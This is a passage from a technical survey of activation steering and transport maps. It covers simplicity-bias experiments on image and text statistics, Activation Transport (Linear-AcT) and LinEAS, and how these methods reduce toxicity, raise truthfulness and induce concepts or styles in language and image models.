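| Quantile matching | The marginal of each pixel value | Correlations between pixels | In proportion to d |
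| Bounded shift | The mean of each pixel value | Everything except the mean | In proportion to d |
| Gaussian map | All means and covariances | Higher-order structure, as far as an affine map can | Memory as d², computation as d³ |

Quantile matching applies the sorted-pairing rule to each pixel and colour channel separately. When Belrose and colleagues matched a photograph of a Pekinese dog to the goldfish class, the grass became slightly darker and the fur reddish, but the dog was still easy to recognise. The edit also matches the variance of each pixel value, but Belrose and colleagues treat it as roughly first-order because an image has only 3,072 variances, compared with about 4.7 million covariances between different pixel values.

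The bounded shift corrects a problem with adding the difference in means, which can push pixel values outside the permitted range from 0 to 1. To raise the mean of one pixel across n images to m, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Add the same amount to all n values so that their mean is m.
2. If the largest value now exceeds 1, set it to 1.
3. Return the other values to their original positions and repeat from step 1, with (nm − 1)/(n − 1) as their new target mean.
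4. Stop when no value exceeds 1.

Suppose the values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and the target mean is 0.7. Adding 0.2 to each would raise the largest to 1.1, so the algorithm sets it to 1. The other two must then average 0.55, so the algorithm adds 0.25 to each, giving 0.35, 0.75 and 1. Cutting off the excess without this correction would give 0.3, 0.7 and 1, whose mean is only 0.67. Lowering a mean works the same way at the other end of the range.

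The Gaussian map has no such safeguard and can produce impossible pixel values. It is also the only one of the three edits whose memory and computing requirements limit the size of the images. Doubling an image's width and height multiplies the memory by 16 and the computation by 64. Belrose and colleagues therefore stopped at 64×64 pixels, where each covariance matrix has about 150 million entries and the computation costs only cents. At 224×224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, one covariance matrix in single precision would take up about 91 gigabytes.

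### The effect appears early and then fades

On CIFAR-10, Belrose and colleagues trained several modern classifiers for 65,536 steps and measured how often they assigned edited images to the target class. Random guessing would give a rate of 10%. An ineffective edit should give a much lower rate, because an accurate network would assign the images to their original class. After 1,024 steps, the convolutional network ConvNeXt V2 assigned over 40% of the images edited with the Gaussian map to the target class. The effect of quantile matching peaked earlier, at about 512 steps. Network size made little difference.

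The effect later faded, and accuracy on the target class often fell below 10%. The early peak and later fall suggest that the images contained both kinds of evidence and that the network changed which kind it relied on. If the edit had only made the images unrecognisable, results should have been near chance at every stage.

A complementary test removes the higher-order statistics. If a network relies only on means and covariances, it should correctly classify images that share only these statistics with a class. Belrose and colleagues drew such images from maximum-entropy distributions, which match the chosen statistics and have as little other structure as possible. For a given mean and covariance, this distribution is a Gaussian. To test first-order statistics, they sampled each pixel independently from its marginal distribution.

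Although the synthetic images of CIFAR-10 classes look nothing like birds or trucks, networks classified many of them correctly early in training. On some datasets, a few networks classified images with independent pixels more accurately than real photographs. Accuracy on first-order images peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on second-order images, as expected under the hypothesis, and both later declined.

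The pattern varies with the data. The decline was small on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, probably because a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance already produces recognisable digits. On photographs of house numbers, no network beat chance on first-order images. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the colours and fonts vary too much for average pixel values to identify a digit.

### Word frequencies as moments

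Text has no pixel values, but a similar test is possible if each token is written as a vector with a 1 in the entry for that token and 0 everywhere else. The product of two entries from vectors at different positions in the text is 1 only if both tokens occur at those positions, so its average is the probability of that pair. Belrose and colleagues prove more generally that the moments of these vectors are the frequencies of token combinations.

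They generated text from the frequencies of single tokens and of adjacent pairs, and evaluated the Pythia language models on it throughout training. The loss reached a low after 64 to 256 steps and rose until about step 1,000, much as in the image experiments. It then fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer the frequencies from the preceding text. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They found that the error from interactions among few tokens levelled off while the models were still learning interactions among many.

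### Later tests of the bias

Quirke and Belrose asked whether networks can still learn when low-order statistics no longer distinguish the classes. They used LEACE to equalise the class means in the training images. To equalise the covariances too, they derived QLEACE, which applies a different Gaussian map to each class and minimises the total transport cost. The table shows how hard CIFAR-10 with normalised pixel values was to learn, measured by the area under the curve of validation loss against training set size. Higher values mean slower learning.

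| Network | Unedited | LEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

Removing the differences in means slowed learning in every case, so the networks benefit from these differences. ConvNeXt learned faster under QLEACE, even though QLEACE removes two kinds of information. This is probably because QLEACE uses a separate map for each class, which leaves a class-specific trace in the higher-order statistics, as the label-aware version of LEACE does. In the main experiments, the loss of the two modern networks dropped abruptly after about 16 passes through the data and ended lower than on unedited images. Such traces probably do not explain the grafting result, because those networks trained on unedited images and could not have learned them.

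*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) found the same order of learning in networks that remove noise from images. For about the first 1,000 steps, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had the same loss on real images as on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. After that, its loss was lower on real images. The paper also proves, in a simplified model with d dimensions, that the number of samples needed to learn pairwise statistics grows in proportion to d, while fourth-order statistics need at least on the order of d³ samples. If the pairwise and fourth-order structure share a common cause, the fourth-order statistics also need only on the order of d samples.

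The cause of the bias in real data is less certain. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics.

### From the input to the last layer

On natural photographs, the mean and covariance of the input have little effect on a fully trained classifier when the rest of the image conflicts with them, so matching them at the input need not control what the network does. On simple data, however, they can still largely determine a trained network's average output. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, approximated a small network trained on MNIST by a quadratic function, whose average output depends only on the mean and covariance of its input. Even at the end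 of training, the approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on Gaussian data with the class means and covariances of the digits.

Matching means and covariances may also have a different effect at late layers than at the input. A typical classifier or language model computes its output scores as an affine function of the last representation, so matching means and covariances there also matches the mean and variance of every score, as it did for the linear classifiers in the MiMiC experiments. Matching them at the input guarantees neither, because the nonlinear layers in between can turn higher-order differences among images into different average scores.

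*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) indirectly supports the idea that moment matching gives more control in late layers than at the input. It reports that in small, fully connected networks, means and covariances account for most of the processing in internal layers, while the input layer also extracts higher-order statistics. MiMiC's results at the last layer are consistent with this finding. The idea is still an inference, because Belrose and colleagues edited only inputs. One could test it by grafting class statistics at each layer of a single trained classifier and checking whether the share of images assigned to the target class rises towards the last layer.

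## Transporting each neuron separately (Activation Transport)

Covariance matrices become unwieldy when an edit covers many layers of a language model. Activation Transport (AcT), which Rodríguez and colleagues developed at Apple, edits dozens of layers without these matrices by fitting a separate one-dimensional map for each neuron, independently of the others.

### What separate maps save and what they lose

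Transporting each neuron separately saves memory. In one setting, Rodríguez and colleagues edit Gemma2-2B, a small language model that Google released in 2024. They edit the output of 52 normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a common size. Each layer has 2,304 neurons. Storing a straight line for every neuron takes two numbers per neuron, or less than a megabyte in total. A Gaussian map for every layer would take about 276 million numbers, or 1.1 gigabytes, and the model would have to multiply by a large matrix at each of these layers for every token.

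The shortage of samples is an equally strong reason to transport each neuron separately. A few hundred sentences are enough to estimate the distribution of one neuron's activations fairly well, but too few to determine a covariance matrix. Errors also accumulate, because the method fits each layer's maps to activations that earlier maps have already changed.

The method ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons each take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, and are independent in the source but always equal in the target. Each neuron has the same marginal in both distributions, so separate maps move nothing. Yet half the source points lie a distance of 2 from the nearest target point, and the squared Wasserstein distance is 2. If a later layer adds the two neurons, the sum has variance 2 in the source and 4 in the target. If toxic and non-toxic text differed only in this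 way, the method would leave the activations unchanged.

Straight-line maps are even more limited. If each neuron's map has positive slope, the moved points keep the source's correlations between neurons, even when every mean and variance matches the target exactly. Any weighted sum of neurons would then have the right mean but generally the wrong variance, whereas MiMiC matches both.

Sorting each neuron separately carries the source distribution exactly onto the target if the neurons' ranks have the same joint distribution in both. The combined map is also optimal, because it is the gradient of a sum of one-dimensional convex functions, which is convex. Rodríguez and colleagues leave joint distributions to future work and do not compare their method with a map that uses correlations, so their experiments can't show how much accuracy is lost by treating neurons separately.

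### Fitting a line to sorted values

The sorted-pairing rule gives the best map for a single neuron, but storing a full quantile function for every neuron would take too much memory. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore approximate the rule with a straight line, a method they call Linear-AcT:

1. Run n source sentences and n target sentences through the model. For each neuron, average the activation over the tokens of each sentence.
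2. Sort the source averages into a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ and the target averages into b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ.
3. Find the slope ω and intercept β that minimise Σ (b_i − ωa_i − β)².
4. If the aim is to suppress a behaviour, record the smallest and largest source averages and apply the line only to activations between them.
5. Run the sentences again with the fitted maps switched on, and use the new activations to fit the next layer.
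6. When the model generates text, replace each activation a with (1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β).

Step 3 is ordinary least squares, with the solution

ω = Σ (a_i − μs)(b_i − μt) / Σ (a_i − μs)² and β = μt − ωμs.

The denominator is the sum of the source's squared deviations. Rodríguez and colleagues mistakenly printed the target's squared deviations in an earlier preprint, but corrected this in the published version. In the running example, {0, 2, 4} and {3, 4, 8} have centred values {−2, 0, 2} and {−2, −1, 3}. The numerator is 10 and the correct denominator is 8, so the slope is 1.25. The preprint's formula gives 10/14, about 0.71, which would narrow the source even though the target is wider.

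| Map | Slope | Where 0, 2 and 4 go | Variance (target: 4.67) | Squared Wasserstein distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 1 | 3, 5, 7 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.25 | 2.5, 5, 7.5 | 4.17 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian map | 1.32 | 2.35, 5, 7.65 | 4.67 | 0.51 |

Linear-AcT's slope is smaller than the Gaussian map's for a general reason. Let r be the correlation between the sorted source values and the sorted target values. Then

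ω = r · σt/σs,

which is the Gaussian slope multiplied by r. The moved points have variance ω²σs² = r²σt², so they fall short of the target's variance unless r is 1. In the example r is about 0.945, and the moved points have 89% of the target's variance.

The shortfall depends on how much the two shapes differ. With a Gaussian source and a uniform target, r is 0.977 and the map reaches 95% of the target variance. If the target has half its mass at each of two points, r is 0.798 and the map reaches only 64%. Rodríguez and colleagues report that most activations in current models have a single peak but differ in spread between behaviours. For such neurons the two slopes should usually be close. (A later section covers maps for targets with several clusters.)

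Linear-AcT falls short of the target's variance, but it is the increasing line that brings one neuron's sample closest to the target in Wasserstein distance. Its slope is never negative, so the moved values stay in order, and the average squared error of the fit equals the squared Wasserstein distance that remains. A mean shift is also an increasing line, so it can't bring the sample closer than Linear-AcT does.

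The Gaussian map has no such guarantee. In the earlier example with outliers, matching the variance raised the squared distance from 2.60 to 3.43. Least squares gives a slope of 0.2, which lowers the squared distance to 1.96 by pulling the source towards 0, where nearly all of the target lies.

### Restricting the range

A line fitted to only hundreds of samples is least reliable at the edges of the source distribution. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore leave activations outside the observed range (the "transport support") unchanged when they suppress a behaviour, but apply the line to all activations when they induce one.

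They tested ranges from the middle fifth of the source values to the whole real line, using Gemma2-2B and the toxicity task described below. For Linear-AcT, the full observed range gave the lowest toxicity among the settings that raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by less than 1. Removing the restriction raised perplexity further.

The restriction also introduces jumps. In the running example, the observed range is 0 to 4, so an activation of 4 moves to 7.5 while one of 4.1 stays unchanged. If λ is fixed, an unrestricted line can be merged into the weights of a neighbouring linear layer, so it adds no computation while the model runs. The restriction prevents this merging.

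The method also fits its lines and ranges to averages over a sentence, but applies them to single tokens. Averages usually vary less than single tokens, so many token activations probably fall outside the range and stay unchanged. The ratio of the two spreads may also differ between averages and single tokens. Averaging still worked better overall than the alternatives in a test on Gemma2-2B. The unedited model scored 53.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Fitting to each sentence's last token reduced toxicity to 0.47% but lowered the MMLU score to 48.5%, while averaging reduced toxicity to 0.70% and kept the score at 51.9%.

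### Refitting layer by layer

An edit at one layer changes the input to the next, so Rodríguez and colleagues work from the first edited layer to the last and refit at each one, as in concept scrubbing.

By the paper's definition, the maps already fitted also apply to the target sentences. This matches how the model will run, since the method has no classifier to decide which inputs to edit, but it also moves the target. Suppose that one neuron averages 0 on source sentences and 2 on target sentences, and that the next layer doubles it, so the target average there is 4 in the unedited model. A mean shift adds 2 to everything, so the averages become 2 and 4, which the next layer turns into 4 and 8. The source has reached the original target average, but the procedure fits another shift to close the remaining gap of 4, which takes the source to 8.

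Fitting every layer to the unedited model would give the same shifts in this example. Real networks are not linear, and normalisation limits how far such overshoot can grow, but the example may explain why refitting made little difference. In six comparisons on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, refitting lowered the share of toxic continuations by 0.02 to 0.09 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. *LinEAS* (2025) instead trains the maps of all layers together, as the next section explains.

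### Earlier steering methods as straight lines

Rodríguez and colleagues show that several earlier steering methods also replace each activation a with ωa + β. Most of them set ω = 1 and differ in how they choose the shift:

- ActAdd (activation addition) uses the difference between the activations for one pair of contrasting prompts.
- CAA (contrastive activation addition) averages this difference over many pairs, which gives the difference in means.
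- ITI (inference-time intervention) has two versions. One uses the difference in means. The other, ITI-c, trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups and moves activations perpendicular to its boundary.

AurA, an earlier method for reducing toxicity, multiplies a neuron's activation by a factor below 1 instead of shifting it. The better the neuron separates toxic from non-toxic sentences, the smaller the factor.

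The paper concludes that most existing methods are equivalent to transporting the mean. The equivalence is exact for CAA and the difference-in-means version of ITI. ActAdd estimates the same shift from a single pair, so its estimate can be far off. ITI-c's direction also depends on the spread of the data, and there may be no strength at which it moves the source mean to the target mean. The common formula helps compare the methods, but they are not all transport maps between the same two distributions.

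Rodríguez and colleagues test the plain shift with Mean-AcT, which sets ω = 1 and β = μt − μs but otherwise follows the same procedure as Linear-AcT. Comparing the two isolates the effect of fitting the slope.

The paper's claim that λ = 1 has a fixed meaning is true for one neuron, because at that strength the sample reaches its fitted destination. By contrast, ITI-c's best strength in the toxicity experiments ranged from 1 to 13 depending on the model and layer. But the fixed meaning applies only to each neuron's sentence averages during fitting, and doesn't imply that single tokens, or the neurons taken together, follow the target distribution. Whether λ = 1 also produces the best behaviour has to be tested experimentally.

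### Reducing toxicity

Rodríguez and colleagues gave each model 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection known to elicit toxic text, and used a classifier to count toxic continuations. They measured side effects by the edited model's perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and by its MMLU score. When a method had an adjustable strength, they chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by less than 1. The table shows each method's results at the type of layer where it worked best, averaged over five runs.

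| Model | Method | Best λ | Toxic continuations (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | No edit | – | 4.17 | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | AurA | – | 2.12 | 14.18 | 53.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | ITI-c | 8 | 0.74 | 14.90 | 52.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | Mean-AcT | 1 | 0.54 | 14.21 | 51.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT | 1 | 0.56 | 14.79 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | No edit | – | 5.80 | 9.06 | 65.3 |
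| Llama3-8B | AurA | – | 1.90 | 9.52 | 65.5 |
| Llama3-8B | ITI-c | 3 | 1.60 | 9.48 | 64.7 |
| Llama3-8B | Mean-AcT | 1 | 1.38 | 9.56 | 64.7 |
| Llama3-8B | Linear-AcT | 1 | 1.35 | 9.56 | 64.5 |

Fitting the slope did not reduce toxicity further than the shift alone, since the difference between the shift and the line on both models is much smaller than the variation between runs. On Gemma2-2B the line raised perplexity by 0.81, compared with 0.23 for the shift, and lowered the MMLU score slightly more. When Rodríguez and colleagues used another language model to judge the continuations instead, the two methods tied on Gemma2-2B, and the shift did somewhat better on Llama3-8B (5.6% toxic against 6.7%).

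The extra perplexity probably arises because the line stretches activations that need no change. Rodríguez and colleagues note that the source is typically narrower than the target when suppressing a behaviour, so slopes tend to be above 1. The method has no classifier to exclude harmless text, so it stretches that text's activations too. In the MiMiC experiments, applying the Gaussian map to every representation likewise damaged ordinary text far more than shifting every representation did.

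The advantage over ITI-c is also smaller than it appears from the toxicity figures alone. On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT lowered toxicity by 0.18 points more than ITI-c, but it lost 1.8 points on MMLU while ITI-c lost 0.5. When both methods edited the attention layers, ITI-c had slightly lower toxicity and a higher MMLU score, but also higher perplexity. Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT were much less sensitive than ITI-c to the choice of layer on this model. ITI-c barely worked at the normalisation layers and did not reduce toxicity at the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

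In nearly every toxicity setting, both versions of AcT worked best at λ = 1. The exceptions were the MLP layers of Llama3-8B, where the best strength was 0.9 for the shift and 0.8 for the line. These results only partly support the claim about λ, because the perplexity limit helped determine the best strength, and Linear-AcT was already close to that limit on Gemma2-2B.

The slope did help preserve variety. Rodríguez and colleagues used Self-BLEU to measure how much the generated sentences overlapped, where a lower score means more varied text. The unedited model scored 0.130, Linear-AcT 0.134, Mean-AcT 0.140 and ITI-c 0.144. The gap between Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT is small but probably real, since it is about twice the standard deviation across runs.

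### Inducing a concept

The slope mattered more for making Gemma2-2B write about a chosen concept. Rodríguez and colleagues tested seven concepts, such as football, clouds and flowers. For each, they used 700 sentences containing the concept as the target sample and 700 sentences about other things as the source sample. They generated 500 sentences at each strength and used another language model to check whether the concept was present.

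With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often at λ close to 1, where the median rate across concepts was 87%. At higher strengths, the text quickly became less fluent and the concept appeared less often. Mean-AcT peaked at a strength of about 2.5. ITI-c matched Linear-AcT's rate and fluency, but at a strength of about 5.

This is the best evidence in the paper that fitting the slope gives λ = 1 a practical meaning. It also shows that a bounded scale does not suit every map, since the shift worked best when it moved the mean well past the target. The explanation suggested for SAKE's results with paraphrases may apply here too. If sentences about a single subject vary less than general text, the line gathers activations around the target mean, while a shift has to move their mean past the target to bring most of them close enough.

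The examples also show that λ = 0.5 doesn't give half as much of a concept in any obvious sense. Given the prompt "Once upon a time", the model at λ = 0.5 wrote about a woman who plays soccer with her friends, while at λ = 1 it wrote about the history of televised football. The concept became more prominent, but the text also changed from a story to something like an encyclopedia article. The target sentences may have differed from the source sentences in style as well as subject, in which case matching their activations would change both.

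### Truthfulness depends on the layer

To test truthfulness, Rodríguez and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest likelihood. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the type of layer edited. "All normalisation" includes the normalisation layers before and after the other layers.

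| Model | Layers edited | No edit | ITI-c | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Attention | 21.05 | 23.18 | 21.62 | 21.71 |
| Gemma2-2B | MLP | 21.05 | 24.53 | 21.98 | 21.93 |
| Gemma2-2B | All normalisation | 21.05 | 23.94 | 25.07 | 26.00 |
| Llama3-8B | Attention | 25.46 | 27.42 | 26.73 | 27.17 |
| Llama3-8B | MLP | 25.46 | 30.11 | 26.17 | 26.41 |
| Llama3-8B | All normalisation | 25.46 | 29.65 | 32.88 | 33.22 |

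Both versions of AcT beat ITI-c only when they edited all the normalisation layers. In that setting, Linear-AcT scored 0.93 points higher than the shift on Gemma2-2B, about three times its standard deviation between runs, and 0.34 points higher on Llama3-8B, which is within the variation. It lost 1.6 and 0.6 points on MMLU respectively, slightly more than the shift did. Most of the gain in truthfulness therefore came from moving the means at the right layers.

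The comparison at the other layers is a little unfair to AcT. Rodríguez and colleagues tuned ITI-c's strength and let it lose about as much on MMLU as the best version of AcT, whereas AcT at λ = 1 usually lost less at these layers. But the slope did harm in the MLP layers of Llama3-8B. Linear-AcT's MMLU score fell to 61.0%, from 65.4% in the unedited model, while with the shift it was 65.0%. The result also varied much more between runs than in other settings.

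In a summary on Apple's website, Rodríguez and colleagues describe the best gains in truthfulness as 4.9-fold and 7.5-fold increases. The scores rose from 21.05% to 26.00% (about 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.24) and from 25.46% to 33.22% (about 8 percentage points, or a factor of 1.30).

### Image styles and unwanted objects

The same procedure works on image generators, with image positions in place of tokens. Rodríguez and colleagues tested it on SDXL and FLUX. The source was 2,048 image captions, and the target was the same captions followed by descriptions of a style, such as watercolour or cyberpunk. They measured the style with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

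On SDXL, Linear-AcT at λ = 1 raised the share of images in the requested style from about 12% to about 95%, while keeping about 80% of the similarity to the original caption. Its effect on style was strongest at λ = 1 on both SDXL and FLUX. ITI-c's effect was strongest at 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX, but at those strengths it tended to exaggerate the style and distort the content. In some of the published SDXL examples, the plain shift failed to produce art nouveau or impressionism where Linear-AcT succeeded. On FLUX, Linear-AcT had a weak effect for some styles, including sketches and watercolours.

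Rodríguez and colleagues also tried to remove objects that the generators drew even though the prompt excluded them. For example, a prompt that ends "without a pink elephant" often produces a pink elephant. They fitted maps from captions that mention the elephant to captions that don't, and did the same for gorillas and white bears. Both the linear map and the shift usually removed the object from SDXL's images and damaged the rest of the picture less than ITI-c did. On FLUX, Linear-AcT sometimes left a white bear or a gorilla in place where ITI-c at a strength of 5 removed it.

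In both image experiments, the source and target captions come in pairs, like SAKE's prompts, but Linear-AcT discards the pairing when it sorts the values. A line fitted to the true pairs would have slope ρ · σt/σs, where ρ is the correlation between paired values. Sorting gives the largest correlation of any pairing, so this slope cannot exceed Linear-AcT's. The paired fit would predict the styled activation for each caption more accurately, but it would also reduce the variation among images. Rodríguez and colleagues did not compare the two fits, although the image data would have allowed it.

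## Training transport maps across all layers together (LinEAS)

Fitting each layer's maps separately ignores what later layers do with the moved activations, so a small error at one layer can become large at the next. In the running example, a neuron has source values {0, 2, 4} and target values {3, 4, 8}. Linear-AcT moves the source to {2.5, 5, 7.5}, which leaves a squared Wasserstein distance of 0.50. Suppose a neuron in the next layer outputs zero when this value is below 4.5 and ten times the excess when it is above. It outputs {0, 0, 35} for the target but {0, 5, 30} for the moved source, whose middle value is now above the threshold. Fitting the best line for this second neuron still leaves a squared distance of 6.59.

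A line that fits the first neuron slightly worse would have avoided this. It sends the source to {2, 4.5, 7} and leaves a squared distance of 0.75. The second neuron then outputs {0, 0, 25}, and multiplying by 1.4 matches its target exactly. The total over both neurons falls from 7.09 to 0.75.

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) find such compromises by training the maps of all layers together, a method they call LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering). The results below come from an early version of their paper, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*. Some figures may differ in the later version, which NeurIPS published in 2025 as *LinEAS*.

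The LinEAS experiments include a clear case of edits that interfere across layers. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, so a shift made at one block persists, and shifts at later blocks add to it. CAA, which adds a difference in means, had no useful effect on Gemma2-2B when applied only at the middle block. Applied at every block, it cut toxic continuations from 4.00% to 0.80%, but the MMLU score fell from 53.0% to 26.9%, barely above guessing. On DeepSeek-7B, the same edit raised perplexity above 1,000. Low toxicity is then little evidence that the edit worked, because random text is not toxic either.

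### The training loss

LinEAS uses the same kind of map as Linear-AcT, a line ωa + b for each neuron, but chooses all the slopes and shifts to minimise one loss:

C = Σ over layers Σ over neurons W2²(moved source values, target values).

With n sentences on each side, a training step works as follows:

1. Run the target sentences through the unedited model and record the activations, averaged over tokens. These never change, so one run is enough for the whole of training.
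2. Run the source sentences through the model with the current maps switched on.
3. For each neuron, sort both sets of values and compute the average squared difference. Add up the results over all neurons and layers.
4. Backpropagate through the model, whose weights stay frozen, to find how the total depends on every slope and shift.
5. Change the slopes and shifts a little in the direction that lowers the total.

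Step 4 works despite the sorting because a small change in the values leaves their order unchanged unless there are ties. Each source value a therefore stays paired with b and contributes 2(a − b)/n to the gradient at its own layer. The slopes and shifts of an early layer also receive gradients from every later layer, which Linear-AcT cannot take into account because it fits each layer separately.

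Keeping the target fixed also prevents the overshoot described in the previous section, where refitting pushed a source average to 8 instead of 4. In LinEAS the target average stays at 4, so after the shift at the first layer, the second layer needs no edit.

The terms for later layers can also measure differences that no single neuron shows in earlier layers. In the earlier example, two neurons, each equal to −1 or 1, are independent in the source but always equal in the target. If a later neuron adds them, the squared Wasserstein distance between its source and target distributions is 2, and the LinEAS objective includes this distance.

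The resulting correction may be undesirable. Setting one neuron's slope to 0 and doubling the sum matches the later neuron perfectly, with a loss of only 1 at the earlier layer. This halves the total loss but erases everything the flattened neuron encoded.

### Movement carries no price

The Wasserstein distance in this loss measures the mismatch that remains after the edit. The loss has no term for how far the edit moved the activations, so in this respect LinEAS is closer to the discrepancy-based methods described earlier than to Monge's problem. A line that reverses the order of a neuron's values can match the target as well as one that keeps it. The loss terms for later layers could favour one of the two lines if those layers respond differently to them, but not because that line moves the points less.

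In practice, the length of training partly limits the size of the edit. Rodríguez and colleagues found that 100 training steps on Qwen-7B reduced toxicity only mildly, while 10,000 gradually damaged the model's general performance. They used 1,000 steps.

### Changing as few neurons as possible

An optional penalty gives LinEAS a different notion of a minimal edit. Training then minimises C + γR, with

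R = κ₁ Σ (‖ω − 1‖₁ + ‖b‖₁) + κ₂ Σ √d (‖ω − 1‖₂ + ‖b‖₂).

Both sums run over layers. For a layer of d neurons, ω and b are the lists of its slopes and shifts, ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values, and ‖·‖₂ is ordinary length. The penalty is zero when every slope is 1 and every shift is 0, which leaves the model unedited.

After each gradient step, the algorithm moves every slope towards 1 and every shift towards 0 by a fixed amount, stopping at 1 or 0 if the move would cross it. With a fixed amount of 0.05, a slope of 1.20 becomes 1.15, while a slope of 1.03 becomes 1. A slope of 1 and a shift of 0 leave a neuron's activation unchanged. The second part of the penalty does the same to a layer's whole list of slopes or shifts, so it can leave entire layers unedited.

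The sparsity penalty leaves more neurons untouched than minimizing squared distance does, but it can move activations further. Suppose a later neuron computes twice one activation plus another, and its value has to rise by 10. Raising the first activation by 4 and the second by 2 achieves this with the smallest squared distance, 20. Raising the first by 5 and leaving the second alone gives the smallest sum of absolute changes, but a squared distance of 25. Minimizing squared distance spreads an edit over all neurons that can contribute, while the sparsity penalty concentrates it on the most effective ones.

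On Qwen-7B, Rodríguez and colleagues increased γ until only about 1% of the neurons were edited, roughly 1,000 out of 100,000. Toxicity fell by about as much as when all the neurons were edited, and both perplexity and MMLU improved. This is fairly direct evidence that a smaller edit has fewer side effects, since the training data and the matching loss stayed the same. However, the improvement may not be due to the number of neurons edited, because the penalty also shrinks the slopes and shifts of the neurons that are still edited. A comparison with a penalty on squared distance, tuned to give the same toxicity, would separate the two explanations.

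The group part of the penalty also led to edits in similar layers for different purposes. In maps that made Gemma2-2B write about five unrelated concepts, the edited layers depended more on the form of the penalty than on the concept. Some settings concentrated the edits in layers 14 to 16, and others in layers 5, 8 and 9.

### Toxicity with 32 sentences per side

For the main comparison, Rodríguez and colleagues gave every method only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and turned off the sparsity penalty. They tested the models on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and on the 2,546 prompts of Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a harder set. The last column shows a far more resource-intensive alternative, a small adapter trained by reinforcement learning. It had a considerable advantage because the toxicity classifier that scored the test also provided its reward.

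| Model | Prompts | No edit | ITI-c | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | RTP | 3.00 | 1.87 | 1.50 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Qwen-1.5B | TET | 23.09 | 18.16 | 13.88 | 12.70 | 7.94 |
| Gemma2-2B | RTP | 4.00 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Gemma2-2B | TET | 13.39 | 7.15 | 7.76 | 4.02 | 3.47 |
| DeepSeek-7B | RTP | 4.30 | 2.83 | 2.23 | 2.30 | 1.97 |
| DeepSeek-7B | TET | 18.62 | 15.18 | 11.08 | 12.09 | 5.07 |
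| Qwen-7B | RTP | 3.92 | 2.97 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.30 |
| Qwen-7B | TET | 25.16 | 20.68 | 16.04 | 15.39 | 6.59 |

(Percentage of toxic continuations.)

LinEAS clearly outperforms Linear-AcT on both sets of prompts only for Gemma2-2B. On Qwen-1.5B the differences are within the variation between runs, and on Qwen-7B only the RTP difference exceeds it. On DeepSeek-7B joint training did not reduce toxicity more than Linear-AcT, but it did slightly less damage to the model, with a perplexity of 8.38 against 8.67 and an MMLU score of 48.1% against 47.7%.

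Even on Gemma2-2B, the lead may not come from joint training alone. Each method edited the type of layer that suited it best, so LinEAS edited normalisation layers, while Linear-AcT and ITI-c edited attention layers. Gemma2-2B has two suitable normalisation layers in each block, so LinEAS edited twice as many neurons there as Linear-AcT. The earlier Linear-AcT paper had reported reducing toxicity on this model to 0.56%. LinEAS also raised perplexity from 14.79 to 15.46, while Linear-AcT left it almost unchanged at 14.78. Their MMLU scores were close, at 52.2% and 52.4%.

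Joint training takes longer. Fitting took 4 seconds for ITI-c, 16 for Linear-AcT, 564 for LinEAS and 5,940 for reinforcement learning. A user only has to fit the maps once per behaviour, and the finished maps take no more compute to run than Linear-AcT's.

The method also works on image generators. Rodríguez and colleagues used 32 captions per side to teach the one-step generator DMD2 styles such as anime and watercolour. Images made with LinEAS and Linear-AcT matched the style descriptions about equally well, with similarity scores of 0.30 and 0.29. But people preferred LinEAS. Ten people compared 100 sets of images and chose the one in each set that best blended prompt and style while staying faithful to the original. They chose LinEAS in 63% of cases, Linear-AcT in 24% and ITI-c in 12%.

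### Combining two maps

A user may want to induce two concepts at once without training a new map for every pair. The simplest way is to apply the two maps one after the other at each neuron. This has no theoretical guarantee of working, because the second map acts on activations that the first has moved out of the source distribution. For example, suppose a neuron has a source mean of 0, which one map moves to 4. The other map is 0.25a + 2, which on its own moves the mean to 2. Applying them in that order gives 0.25 × 4 + 2 = 3, so the second map shrinks the first map's shift from 4 to 1. The opposite order generally gives a different result.

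Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on Gemma2-2B with the concepts day, night, elephant, football and fishing. They fitted each map to 50 sentences about the concept and 50 generic ones, generated 200 continuations of "Once upon a time", and had another language model check which concepts appeared.

| Method | One map: its concept appears | Two maps: a given concept appears | Two maps: both appear |
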